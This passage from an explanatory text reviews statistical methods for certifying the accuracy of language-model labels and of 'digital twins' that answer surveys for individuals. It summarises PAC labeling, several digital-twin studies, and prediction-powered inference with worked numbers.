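Suppose Ana wants a complete list of answers for her 10,000 actions, some from her and some from the model. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method that limits the share of wrong answers in the whole list. The paper treats the list as fixed, so the only randomness is in which questions the method samples, and it counts the human expert's answers as correct.

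The expert first answers a random sample of the questions. For each possible cut-off, the method uses these answers to calculate an upper limit on the number of errors in the list if the model answered every question on which its uncertainty is below that cut-off. The method then takes the lowest cut-off at which the limit exceeds the tolerated error ε, and the expert answers every question with uncertainty at or above that cut-off. Raising the cut-off can only add errors, so trying many cut-offs again requires no correction.

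With ε = 5%, Ana's list can contain 500 errors. If she answers 8,000 questions herself and the model answers 2,000, all 500 could be among the model's answers, which would make it wrong 25% of the time. *Trust or Escalate* would limit the error rate on those 2,000 answers. The limit for the whole list is more useful if Ana cares about the total number of mistakes rather than who made them.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three sets of texts that GPT-4o had labelled. They set the error limit at 5% and the confidence level at 95%, and compared the method with a fixed rule that accepted GPT-4o's label whenever its stated confidence was above 90%. "Saved" is the share of items that no human had to label.

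| Task | Errors, GPT-4o alone | Fixed rule: errors | Fixed rule: saved | PAC labeling: errors | PAC labeling: saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 3.0% | 18% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 10.1% | 63% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 7.1% | 50% | 3.8% | 18% |

Each error shown for PAC labeling is the level that 95% of runs stayed below. The fixed rule exceeded the 5% error limit on two of the three tasks because GPT-4o was wrong 14–17% of the time when it reported more than 90% confidence. This rate is the rule's errors divided by the share of labels it accepted. Requiring 95% confidence kept the errors below 1.2% on all three tasks but saved only 3–25% of the human labels.

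These savings would not help Ana much. If the method saved her 14% of the work, she would still have to answer 8,600 questions, which would take 18 to 23 hours. Better predictions and better measures of uncertainty would reduce the work further. In the test on articles, a program that learned whether to send each article to GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the saving to 42%.

### Digital twins

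A digital twin is a model that answers as one particular person. Researchers usually make one by putting the person's past answers, or an interview with them, into a language model's prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes an influential example from 2024, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours, and the model received the full transcript, about 6,500 words. Participants also answered survey questions and played economic games, then repeated both two weeks later.

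Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency over the two weeks. The twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey (a long-running American opinion survey), 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 in the economic games. Adding other survey answers to the interview raised the General Social Survey score to 0.86, while twins with only demographic information scored 0.74 on that survey.

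In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for similar tests. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over three sessions. Each person's language-model twin was given their answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The researchers held out the answers to 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and to a set of purchase decisions. They repeated the held-out questions in a fourth session to measure how consistently people answered.

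In the main analysis, the twins had an accuracy of 71.7%. Participants matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or about 72% of human consistency, because a guess close to the right answer on a numerical scale earns partial credit. The twins' 88% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. They covered about 56% of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency.

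Toubia and colleagues chose the held-out questions for their subject matter rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. The scores therefore estimate accuracy on those experiments and purchases but give no guarantee about other questions.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose 90% of people say they don't expect harm from archiving old newsletters. A model that answers "no" for everybody is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual. A twin can likewise get a high average score by giving the most common answer to each question.

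In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested for this with the people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. They also tried giving the model less information. For each outcome, the correlation in the table measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

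| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by just over one percentage point compared with knowing nothing about the person, and did not raise it significantly compared with the demographic facts. They improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen, using the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Whether their twins both answer 3 or answer 3 and 5, each twin is wrong by one point, but the twins that answer 3 and 5 get the difference between the two people right.

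Even the full twins' answers varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had an average correlation above 0.23.

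Kinzinger and Hartmann found much larger benefits from personal information than Peng and colleagues did. They randomly held out 183 questions from a German household survey. For 500 participants, the best twins reached 78.8% accuracy, and the best correlation was 0.59. In a direct comparison using one model, personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 points. One likely reason for the larger benefits is that many of the German questions are about facts such as housing, work and migration, which may be easy to infer from a person's other answers, while answers to new questions about attitudes are harder to predict.

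Because the German questions were held out at random, they could provide a certificate for each participant, but only a weak one. Participants had answered about 70 of these questions on average. If a twin averages 78.8% on 70 random questions, the Chernoff bound shows at 95% confidence only that its average over the whole pool is above 65%. One of the models scored about 65% without any personal information.

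In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied what twins predict when they get the individual's answer wrong. They gave two language models profiles of 14,000 people from a European survey, including each person's country and personal values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions for each person. They also used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answer.

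The profile was part of the problem, since it explained only 19% of the variation in people's answers. But an ordinary statistical estimate of the typical answer still had a correlation of 0.44 with the individual's answer, which was better than either language model did. The estimate had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions. Running the models repeatedly didn't recover the missing differences between people, because the models' answers varied little from run to run.

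A longer history of the person's answers helps somewhat. Jia, Sharma and colleagues used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They built twins from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later ones, with 500 people in each of two tasks. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 gave the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time without personal data, and 53.1% of the time with a summary of the person's history and the most relevant past answers. With the same information, the best of the three models reached 53.6%.

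Personal data did more to bring the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. The twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers. If Ana has unusual views about what causes harm, her twin will probably be less accurate than average, and she can't tell this from a good average score.

### Valid estimates for a population

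Sometimes we only need to know what a group believes, not what Ana in particular believes. Suppose a company with 100,000 users wants to know how many of them expect harm from automatic file deletion. A language model predicts that 30% do. The company also asks 400 random users, and 48% say yes, while the model predicted yes for only 31% of the same 400. The model's predictions are about 17 points too low, so the company adds 17 points to the original 30% and estimates that 47% of its users expect harm.

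This is prediction-powered inference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, write the estimate as

λ · (average prediction for the N users nobody asked) + average of (Y − λ · Ŷ) over the n users who answered,

where Y is a user's answer, Ŷ is the model's prediction and λ is now the weight given to the model. With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. For any fixed λ, the random sample corrects the model's average error, so the estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are.

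Valid estimates can still be imprecise. Suppose the model wrongly predicted "no" for 100 of the 400 users and wrongly predicted "yes" for 32, which produces the 17-point difference. With λ = 1, the estimate is then less precise than the plain 48% from the survey. The best weight is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 47.6% with the precision of a survey of about 456 people. In general, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a share

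ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers across users. With the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, twins could save at most 4% of a survey's participants. With the German survey's 0.59, they could save about 35%.

The company's estimate is valid even though the model was wrong about 132 of the 400 users, or 33%. Many of its mistakes cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help Ana if she is one of the 132. The assistant could also use the method on her own pool to estimate how many of the 10,000 actions she expects to cause harm. It would get a valid total without learning which actions they are.

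### Can twins replace some of the people?

Wang and colleagues call twins statistically substitutable if a study with fewer people, plus the twins' predictions, is at least as precise as the full study. To replace a tenth of the participants, the correlation between the twins' predictions and people's answers has to be above √0.1, or about 0.32, even with unlimited predictions. When a study compares two groups, the twins must predict how people within the same group differ, because the study is trying to measure the difference between the groups.

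They checked this for 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The median correlation within groups was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. At the full study sizes, the twins could not make up for missing even 10% of the participants in any of 500 simulated repetitions of each experiment. In one experiment about how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for humans, but their correlation with individuals was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

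Wang and colleagues then tried a more favourable case, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how hostile the other party was to them. The models were given each person's party, which should help a lot with these questions. Of the six models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, and none reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. Newer models matched the human averages better than older models from the same families, but didn't always have higher correlations.

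These correlations measure how well twins distinguish between people, not whether Ana's twin is accurate enough for her. If she agrees with most people about most actions, a twin that gives the usual answers may be accurate enough. A random sample of her own answers would certify its accuracy, as it would for any other predictor.

### A cut-off without a guarantee

In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built a system in which twins fill in part of a survey for the people they represent. They recruited 88 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys about topics such as crime, health and immigration. GPT-4o then predicted the worker's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The system accepted a predicted answer if GPT-4o gave it a probability above 75%. Otherwise, the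 worker had to answer the question.

The researchers chose a 75% confidence cut-off because it seemed to balance accuracy against the number of questions the twin could answer. The twins answered 51% of the questions, and their answers differed by an average of 0.97 points from those the workers later gave themselves. The average error over all 43 questions was 1.22 points, which implies about 1.5 on the questions left to the workers. The twins were therefore more accurate when the model was more confident, but the 75% cut-off did not guarantee any limit on how often a twin would misrepresent its worker.

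The same design could provide a guarantee. The researchers could count an answer as wrong if it is more than one point off, draw the test questions at random from a defined pool, and choose each worker's cut-off by the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*. But each twin answered only about 22 of the 43 questions. Even if none of those answers were wrong, the upper limit on a twin's error rate would be 12.7% at 95% confidence.

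Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 accepted answers without a mistake, or about 57 test questions if the twin accepts half of them. The worker would have to answer all 57, and the twin would then save about half the work on later questions, so it would reduce the worker's total work only after more than a hundred further questions from the same pool. If the next researcher asks about something else, the worker needs a new test.
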